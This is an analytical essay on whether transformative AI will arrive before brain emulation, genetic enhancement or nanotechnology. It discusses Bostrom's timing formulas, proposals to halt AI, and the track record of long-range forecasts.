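Under the new framing, a biological catastrophe could still come before transformative AI, because a model can help a biologist correct a mistake without being able to replace most human workers or improve its own design. But the new framing no longer assumes that biotechnology and AI have separate timetables, and this changes how much risk there is in the period before transformative AI.

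Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century is equivalent to about 0.034% a year, if the risk is spread evenly. On the older view, with machine intelligence perhaps 50 years away, the chance of a biological catastrophe before then would be about 1.7%. If transformative AI is only ten years away, the same yearly risk adds up to 0.34%, and biotechnology looks much less urgent as an earlier danger. But if the AI systems built along the way make the yearly risk five times higher, the total is back to 1.7%. Nobody knows the real multiplier. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 is for a single task with older models, and it doesn't measure how many people would try.

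The preferred order of technologies has changed less than the predicted order. Bostrom wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear before biological weapons spread, and that advice holds whether an attacker learns from a journal, a colleague or a chatbot. RAND's recommended defences include controls on DNA orders and faster detection of misuse, which would also help against attackers without AI. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Factories, stockpiles and clinical trials take years to organise, so work on these defences would have to start well before anyone knows how much the next models could help an attacker.

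## What the holders of the older views say now

In 2014 Bostrom preferred that enhanced humans come before superintelligent machines. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), he considers how soon people should launch superintelligent AI and how long it is worth waiting to make it safer.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching is better than never launching if

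(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97%.

The choice changes if safety research can lower the risk. Suppose the risk starts at p and falls exponentially at rate r, while the yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it halves each year, the best delay is four years. If it falls by only 1% a year, the formula gives no delay, because too many people would die of other causes while the risk barely moved.

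Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In the same paper he lists cures for all diseases, rejuvenation and, more speculatively, mind uploading among the possible results of superintelligence. He had earlier discussed uploading as a possible route to superintelligence. Effective anti-ageing medicine would change his timing if it came first. He calculates that if people were confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could spend 50 years making AI safer with no more risk of death than ten years carries today.

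*Optimal timing for superintelligence* is less of a reversal than it seems, because it leaves out future generations. Bostrom notes that when they count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make a permanent catastrophe less likely, as he argued in 2003. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom told a critic that the paper's stance was not the one he would endorse all things considered. That reply did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* (2026) read the paper as a case for speeding up AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the paper, Bostrom neither repeats nor withdraws his old preference for enhanced humans. He mentions genetically engineered geniuses in a footnote, as somebody else's proposal.

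### Hanson, Drexler, Shulman and Sandberg

Hanson has kept more of his earlier view than the others. The publisher's summary of *The Age of Em* (2016) dates cheap emulations to "within perhaps a century", so slow progress on emulation in the ten years since has not proved him wrong. The speed of AI progress is harder to reconcile with his view, because he had expected AI to take centuries at past rates. In his blog post *AI Risk, Again*, written in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he still thought fears of an AI suddenly escaping control depended on several unlikely assumptions. The post is more about the danger of AI than about which technology comes first. His guess that emulation was slightly more likely to come first dates from when GPT-3 was in the news, before most of the evidence against it appeared.

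Drexler turned to AI before language models became famous. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that superhuman abilities would probably come from many specialised AI services, which would increasingly automate AI research, without anyone having to build a single self-improving agent. In a 2024 essay he still held that advanced nanotechnology was possible, and argued that AI had unblocked progress towards it, largely through protein design.

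In a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman focused on AI rather than emulation or embryo selection. He described a feedback loop in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, followed by a very fast expansion of robots and factories. Much of his earlier economic analysis still applies, because a company can copy a trained AI as easily as it could copy an emulated worker.

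Sandberg has continued to work on emulation. In 2023 he took part in a Foresight Institute workshop in Oxford on whether faster work on emulation could still help to make AI safe. Someone who expects AI to come first could also ask that question, so his taking part does not show which technology he expects first. Bostrom thanks Sandberg for comments on the 2026 paper, but that does not mean Sandberg agrees with it. The statements by Drexler, Shulman and Sandberg are all at least two years old, so any of the three may have changed his mind since.

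### AI first, and the other technologies through AI

Many people now treat the order as settled and expect AI to develop the other technologies. They can hold this view without thinking AI is safe, as long as they believe that nobody will stop it and that it will then do much of the research on brains, genes and molecular machines. Deep learning already does some of this research on a small scale, by tracing neurons in brain scans and designing proteins.

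How soon the other technologies would follow is much less certain. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, but an enhanced child would still take twenty years to grow up. The expectation that the other technologies will follow also depends on people being able to control or trust the AI, because nobody will get them if it kills everyone.

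### Halting AI so that enhanced humans come first

Yudkowsky still expects AI to come first if nobody intervenes, but he no longer wants anyone to build it soon. The institute he founded once hoped to create a safe self-improving AI itself. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, the ban would cover the computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms.

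In an online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain what could follow a ban. They think the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, is solvable but beyond today's researchers. They compare AI researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge of how to make gold from a feeling of enlightenment. A failed alchemist could try again, but a failed attempt at superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. They argue that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't. These people would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so their motives should be far easier to understand than an AI's.

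Yudkowsky and Soares find it "very uncertain" whether enhancement would work in practice, and they accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab by the enhanced group. They would start with visibly altruistic people, raise intelligence slowly and put the group in a well-designed institution. They also insist that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because even brilliant researchers would need years or decades to solve the problem.

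Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, has compared the methods in most detail. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (October 2024), he set a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that fewer than one person in a hundred billion would reach naturally. These are his main options:

| Method | How it would work | Main obstacles |
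|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Make a child from a cell that has many genetic variants linked to high IQ | Nobody can reliably give such a cell the chemical marks on its DNA that an embryo needs; the child has to grow up |
| Editing adult brains | Change the same variants in brain cells | Hard to deliver, can damage DNA, and adds perhaps 30 to 45 IQ points at most |
| Connecting brain areas | Link distant parts of one brain with electrodes | Implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, and more than a million may be needed |
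| Transplanting neurons | Grow over 100 million neurons and add them to a brain | Nobody can grow good enough neurons, and they might not integrate |
| Brain emulation | Copy a brain into software and improve the copy | Little is known about the slower processes in neurons; partial success could advance AI |

Benson-Tilsen wrote of germline engineering, "This is the way that will work." His arithmetic supports a smaller gain than his goal. He assumes that laboratories could apply ten standard deviations of selection to a polygenic score that explains at least a ninth of the variance in IQ. The gain would be

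10 × √(1/9) × 15 = 50 IQ points.

Seven standard deviations is 105 points, so he would need a better score, more selection or parents who were already exceptional. The lower figure that a critic of embryo selection gives for current scores is 4.9% of the variance explained. With such a score, the same selection would add about 33 points. Even that would take an average person to about the top 2%.

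### How long the halt would have to last

For the plan to work, governments would have to halt AI for decades, somebody would have to make enhancement work in that time, and its results would have to stay out of AI research. The length of the halt depends mostly on biology. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), a reply that appears to be Benson-Tilsen's suggests that with $200 million to $1 billion, the technique for strong genetic enhancement might be ready in five to ten years. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (March 2026) puts the time from birth to active researcher at 20 to 25 years. If the enhanced researchers then need five to twenty years to make AI safe, the whole halt would last

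The total is 30 years (5 + 20 + 5) at the short end and 55 years (10 + 25 + 20) at the long end.

Others expect enhancement to take longer. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's post thought that researchers would have to watch a cautiously modified first generation grow up before attempting larger changes, and guessed that even 20 to 30 extra IQ points were about 50 years away. Another, who had studied enhancement for a few years before moving to AI alignment, commented on the LessWrong copy of Benson-Tilsen's overview that there was not nearly enough time for a single generation. Benson-Tilsen thinks that AI may well be many decades away even without a ban, although this was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, and that if AI is that far away, bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still help.

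A long halt also means that many people alive today would die before it ended. Bostrom's figures make it possible to compare a halt with an immediate launch. Suppose the halt works perfectly, so that superintelligence carries no risk afterwards. The halt then gives a longer life expectancy only if launching immediately would be more dangerous than the figure in the last column:

| Length of halt | Share of people alive today who survive it | Risk of immediate launch above which the halt is better |
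|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 78% | 21% |
| 20 years | 61% | 38% |
| 30 years | 47% | 51% |
| 40 years | 37% | 61% |
| 50 years | 29% | 69% |

Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk of disaster is close to 100%, so they consider a halt of any of these lengths clearly worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would reject all of them if they cared only about people alive now, but could accept even the longest if they also cared about future generations, since a 20% chance of losing the whole human future is enormous. Most of the disagreement over how long a halt is worth accepting therefore comes from different estimates of the risk and different views about whose lives count.

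### Keeping the halt in force

Enforcement looks like the hardest condition to meet. AI companies' pauses in 2026 have so far been partial and short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, reports that the company stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could safely use up its lead over competitors on extra precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months. A halt lasting decades would need governments to enforce it, and it would have to include every country able to build advanced AI.

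It would also get harder to enforce over time. A dollar bought ten times more computing power every 6.4 years on the slower of the two hardware trends in the 2008 emulation roadmap. If that continued for 30 years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $20,000. A ban on computing infrastructure would slow the trend, perhaps a great deal, but it would also have to hold back much of the ordinary computer industry. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further. Benson-Tilsen points out that officials can find a large data centre by its chips, energy use and heat, whereas people can look for new algorithms using ordinary computers and conversation.

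Bostrom lists many ways for a ban to go wrong. A country could cheat in secret, or exempt its armed forces, which would move the work somewhere less open. If the ban covered AI models but not chips and algorithms, progress might be explosive once the ban ended. A stricter ban would reduce these dangers but create others. It would need a powerful system of surveillance, and it might become permanent because no country would be left to continue the work. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that all of this is better than extinction. That reply is strong if they are right about the risk, but it doesn't show that governments could maintain a ban for two generations.

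The plan might also create loopholes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI designed only for biotechnology could speed up enhancement. Inspectors would then have to tell permitted AI from forbidden AI for decades, while the permitted kind kept improving.

### Keeping the results out of AI research

Enhanced people might use their intelligence to build AI. Benson-Tilsen wrote in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) that he might talk himself out of working on enhancement, and two months later he published a long list of reasons why it could make AI more dangerous. He distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven methods with large budgets, from "Blue" research, which looks for fundamentally new ideas. Blue research depends more on difficult ideas, so enhancement would help it more, and it is also harder to police.

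Alignment research might benefit less than AI development. AI developers can run many experiments in parallel and combine the ideas that work. Alignment researchers often cannot test their ideas before the dangerous system exists, and much of their progress comes from learning why a whole class of solutions fails. Legislators and the public would gain even less, because convincing them takes time and patient explanation more than intelligence. Regulators could therefore fall behind the developers they regulate.

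The outcome depends partly on who gets enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen team. Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone could use the technology, because he thinks restricting it would be mostly infeasible and ethically very fraught. Nobody could then choose the enhanced people for their altruism or stop them from working for an AI company. One commenter added that very few of the most intelligent people alive today are trying to reduce the risk from AI, so more intelligence may not bring better judgement about it. Benson-Tilsen still expects enhancement to reduce the risk overall. Some of his objections would matter a great deal if the ban was already weak, but less if it worked.

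Emulation does worse on this condition, since partial results could produce brain-like AI before anyone had a faithful copy of a person. Benson-Tilsen adds that skull size would not limit an emulation as it does an enhanced person. An emulation's values might also drift. The older parts of the brain are especially important for values, and he thinks they would be harder to model accurately because their cells vary more than those of the cortex. Builders who filled the gaps by trial and error could end up with a capable mind that no longer shared the original person's values. Enhanced humans are therefore the better candidate for anyone who wants to restore an older order by halting AI, even though they would take at least a generation.

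Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a ban doesn't depend on human enhancement. They ask people who dislike enhancement to support the ban anyway and argue about the next step later. Benson-Tilsen writes that delaying AI helps only if it eventually leads to a way out of the danger. That is too strict, because a delay also gives ordinary researchers more time and, if the risk is high, lets people live longer. But a ban with no plan for ending it is closer to the permanent halt that Bostrom fears.

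### Emulation whatever the order

Some researchers want to emulate brains even if AI comes first. Schons first hoped that emulation would make AI safer, because he thought AI models might act more in line with human values if people could transfer thought and behaviour from human brains into them. In his January 2026 essay for Asimov Press, he wrote that he was "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development". He now gives mainly scientific reasons for wanting emulation.

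An emulated brain would let scientists do experiments that are impossible or unethical in a living one. They could switch off a group of neurons, watch how every other neuron responds, restore the original state and try something else. Schons hopes this would save resources in mental health research and help explain how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* also argues that no other tool, including AI, combines biological realism with so much experimental control. For example, a language model can imitate a depressed person's conversation, but its internal workings are too different from a brain's to show what has gone wrong in a depressed person's neurons.

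This case still holds if AI comes first. An emulated mouse would be useful to neuroscientists even if AI could already do most human jobs, and a partial model of one brain region could be useful long before that. The Carboncopies Foundation, which in December 2025 called itself the only organisation working on whole brain emulation from data collection to ethics, also lists medicine and neuroscience among its reasons for the work.

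AI affects how urgent brain emulation research is. If much better AI arrives within ten years, it could trace neurons and fit brain models far more cheaply than people can now, which is a reason to postpone some of the analysis. But it would still need measurements from real brains, which take years of laboratory work to collect. Researchers who want emulation for science therefore have a good reason to keep recording and scanning brains now. For those who want it mainly for safety, as Schons once did, emulation is useful only if it arrives in time to influence how people build AI.

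## What the reversal shows about forecasting the order of technologies

Anyone who hopes that emulation or enhanced humans will arrive in time to affect AI needs to estimate how long each would take. The forecasters of 2008 to 2014 faced the same problem, and their experience suggests three lessons. A path that is easy to describe can still be long. A technology whose arrival date is uncertain has a better chance of coming first than its average date suggests. And forecasters should ask what a sudden rise in funding could buy. These lessons are easier to see in hindsight, so each needs testing on cases where it could have misled people.

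### An easy description and a long path

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom thought that scanning, translation and simulation all looked attainable through incremental progress, very roughly by the middle of the century. But emulation needs all three. If each had a 70% chance of being ready by 2050, and the chances were independent, the chance of having all of them would be only

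0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%.

People tend to overrate detailed forecasts, because detail makes a story more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. A roadmap can have the same effect, since every step it describes makes the goal easier to imagine.

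This is a reason to lower the odds for emulation, but not to raise them for AI. AI also needed several things at once, and nobody had written them down in 2008. Some roadmaps also work. The programmer Luu recalls that chip companies raced to beat the schedule in their industry's roadmap and for a while succeeded. The Human Genome Project announced its completion in 2003, two years ahead of its original plan.

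Those projects began with machines that already did the job on a small scale, whereas nobody had emulated even the worm. A forecaster could have noticed this difference in 2008, so the useful lesson is that a roadmap deserves more trust when somebody has already completed every step on a small scale.

### How uncertainty can put a technology first

Suppose a forecaster in 2010 expects emulation in 2060, with a standard deviation of 12 years, and AI in 2070, with a standard deviation of 35 years. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that both dates follow bell curves and are independent of each other. The gap between the two dates then averages 10 years, with a standard deviation of

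√(12² + 35²) = 37 years.

AI has a probability of about 0.39 of making up those 10 years (10 ÷ 37 = 0.27 standard deviations) and coming first. Its probability of arriving before 2035 is about 0.16, compared with 0.02 for emulation. The forecaster should therefore expect emulation first, but if either arrives before 2035, it will probably be AI.

Extra uncertainty can make a technology with a later average date the favourite when there are four candidates, but never when there are only two. If molecular manufacturing and enhanced humans have the same distribution of dates as emulation, again independently, AI comes first 29% of the time and each of the others about 24%. AI is then the most likely to come first, despite having the latest average date.

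The example slightly overstates AI's chance of coming first. Its bell curve for AI is so wide that about 4% of the dates fall before 2010, and the forecaster could have ruled those out. Without them, AI's chance of arriving before emulation falls to 37%, and AI is only slightly more likely than the next technology to come first among all four. The dates are also not really independent, since faster computers help both AI and emulation.

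Bostrom reasoned in roughly this way when he ruled out early emulation but not early AI. But the same argument was available in 1970, when nobody knew how many insights AI needed, and AI did not come early. The argument also favours any technology that nobody understands. A wide range of dates should reflect some evidence that early success is possible, such as falling hardware costs, and not just ignorance. Even with such evidence, a wide range is a better reason to prepare early for AI than to predict that AI will come first.

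### What a sudden rise in funding could buy

Some people did ask what more money could buy, and got the right answer. Luu, who joined Google in 2013, recalled about a decade later that quite a few people there had independently wanted the company to bet heavily on deep learning in 2012, and that it seemed obvious to them that a billion dollars of specialised hardware would be worth buying. He adds that a competitor with the same information misjudged this for years.

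Asking the question would also have led to sensible answers about the other technologies, because money alone could not supply the missing neuroscience or make enhanced children grow up faster. The Human Brain Project's failure to simulate a human brain supports the point about neuroscience.

But a forecaster who knows what a technology could achieve with enough money still has to guess whether anyone will spend it, and nobody has spent that much on molecular manufacturing. AI's largest investors waited for AlexNet and the scaling laws, so forecasters in 2008 might have done better to ask which cheap experiment, if it worked, would persuade investors to fund a bigger one.

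Even a correct forecast of an input can lead to a wrong conclusion. The futurist Patrick Dixon predicted roughly how cheap telephone lines would become, but concluded that people would have many of them at home. As with the waiting times for scarce inputs, the hard part is knowing what a cheaper input will make possible.

### One event, explained afterwards

The main objection to these lessons is that they come from a single case whose outcome everyone now knows. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while people told that the British had won gave it 57%, although they were supposed to judge from the same account. Someone who knows that language models succeeded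 will probably find the early signs clearer than they were.

Later experiments found that people show less of this bias if they first explain how things could have turned out differently. In this case, if emulation were ahead in 2026, commentators would probably credit its roadmap, with its clear goal and measurable steps, and blame AI's failure on the lack of a plan. That weakens the lesson about easy descriptions, because the same facts would have supported the opposite conclusion. The lesson about uncertainty holds up better, since it is mostly arithmetic and would be true whichever technology had come first.

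Luck also helped AI. Gamers paid for the development of the graphics chips that trained AlexNet, and people filled the internet with text for reasons unrelated to training AI. A rough estimate from the two hardware trends in the emulation roadmap is that AI would have been delayed by about four to six years if researchers' computers had done a tenth as much work per dollar. That delay would have been far too short for emulation to catch up.

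Text is harder to replace, but the internet was not the only source. Google had scanned more than 20 million books by 2012. At about 100,000 tokens each, they contain

20 million × 100,000 = 2 trillion tokens,

which is more than the 1.4 trillion that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Copyright disputes might have kept developers from using them, and books contain few of the conversations and computer programs found online. Still, the accidents probably changed AI's date more than its place in the order. Emulation had no comparable luck, because nobody had a commercial reason to record every neuron in a brain.

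Another, simpler reason for caution is that none of the four technologies has arrived in its transformative form. Only the expected order has reversed so far, and people are drawing lessons from that before the actual order is known.

### How well people have forecast decades ahead

One way to avoid relying on a single case is to study many old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for Open Philanthropy. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one, but learned little from any of them. Most of the forecasters had not said how confident they were, and many forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, for example, included no definition of such a machine. There was also seldom a simple baseline, such as extending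 the existing trend, for judging whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

The best-designed studies, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, mostly covered shorter periods. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts he studied had come due.

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, was more encouraged. He asked a small research firm, Arb, to score the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so nobody could accuse him of picking people known for having been right. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and judged whether each prediction had come true and how far it had departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years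 ahead, leaving out the ambiguous ones:

| Writer | All predictions correct | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb filled in dates from each writer's average. Leech's report on the project, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), concluded that the writers "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either". Karnofsky thought this was good enough to justify taking forecasts of transformative AI seriously, since the forecasters had worked much harder than three novelists making casual guesses.

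Luu reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a different sample. He took futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and found many of their predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of those he could score, Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. For comparison, he added some people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right, mostly over five to ten years. Luu thought the better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and examined their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. He admits that choosing the good forecasters from memory could have biased the comparison.

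Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Luu scored Kurzweil at 7% using the same Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had used to credit him with 86%. Another project checked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 and found nearly three false or mostly false predictions for every one that was true or mostly true.

None of these studies tested whether people could predict the order in which technologies arrive. Order could be easier to predict than dates, since a forecaster who expects everything twice as soon as it comes will get every date wrong but the order right. It could also be harder, because the forecaster has to be about equally wrong about fields that have little in common. The studies do support modest confidence. A careful person might be right about half the time on a difficult question decades ahead, which is often enough to take such forecasts seriously but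 not to be nearly certain of them.

### Current forecasts for AI and emulation

Today's forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

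Metaculus, a public forecasting website, collects predictions of when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on academic and programming questions. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives the site's even-odds date as 2033, and by July 2026 Metaculus showed October 2032.

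On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the earliest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date | Condition |
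|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as most of the panel would judge it | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | It arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | The same (80% likely) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
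| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |

There are far fewer forecasts for emulation. Sandberg's 2014 median of 2064 is 14 years later than the median from the Institute's experts, and the middle half of his dates is also about 14 years later. If both technologies arrive and their dates are independent, AI has about a 70% chance of coming first. The surveys of 2012 and 2013 gave roughly the same probability. Someone who trusts the expert panel and Sandberg's model therefore has little reason to be more confident today than a decade ago that AI will come first. The case for AI coming first is much stronger with Metaculus's date, because only 2.4% of Sandberg's emulation dates fall before 2040.

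AI could also transform the economy before it meets the Institute's demanding definition. The same experts gave AI a 70% chance of being at least as important as electricity by 2040 and a 35% chance of being at least as important as agriculture.

### Whether these forecasts repeat the old mistake

Recent evidence suggests that most forecasters still underestimate how quickly AI's abilities improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem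 in mathematics. An AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to fade. Forecasters in 2008 made a similar mistake when they did not expect training compute to grow so fast. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. A transformative technology has to change the economy, so underestimating AI's test scores does not prove that they predicted the transformation too late.

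The AI Futures Project could be making a different old mistake, that of treating a detailed roadmap as a sign that a technology is close. It describes a series of milestones, from automated programmers to superhuman researchers to AI that can do all white-collar work, and estimates when AI will reach each one. This detail may make AI look closer, as brain emulation's roadmap did for emulation in 2008. Nobody has yet demonstrated the later milestones, even on a small scale.

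The group's dates have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its member Daniel Kokotajlo's even-odds date for automated programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the biggest influence on the group's forecasts was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They were right to change their minds when the evidence surprised them, but they acknowledge that their rushed analysis may contain errors. METR's estimate was also uncertain, and it would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

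If they are right, the other technologies have no time to catch up. A child from an embryo chosen this month would be about four months old at the end of 2027. If AI arrives twenty years later than they predict, it would still come before Sandberg's median date for emulation. The prediction that AI will come first can therefore be right even if the predicted date for AI is far off.

### Results that would show AI-first to be wrong

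A disappointing decade for AI would not be enough to overturn the AI-first judgment, because the other technologies might be slower still. These results would be:

- **An emulation that remembers, while AI stalls.** An emulated mouse passes the roadmap's memory test by finding its way through a maze that the living mouse had learned, while emulations of untrained mice get lost. Meanwhile, a hundredfold increase in training compute leaves AI no better at open-ended research. Emulation would then mainly need more scanning, which money can buy, and AI would need an idea that money might not.
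- **A molecular machine that copies itself.** A laboratory builds an assembler that makes a working copy of itself from simple chemicals, then uses the copies to manufacture ordinary goods cheaply, all before AI can replace most human workers.
- **A halt that lasts.** Governments stop advanced AI, inspectors confirm for more than twenty years that nobody is cheating, and a generation of strongly enhanced adults starts work before the halt ends.

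The mouse experiment could come soonest, though even on Schons's optimistic estimate the brain map alone would take about five years.
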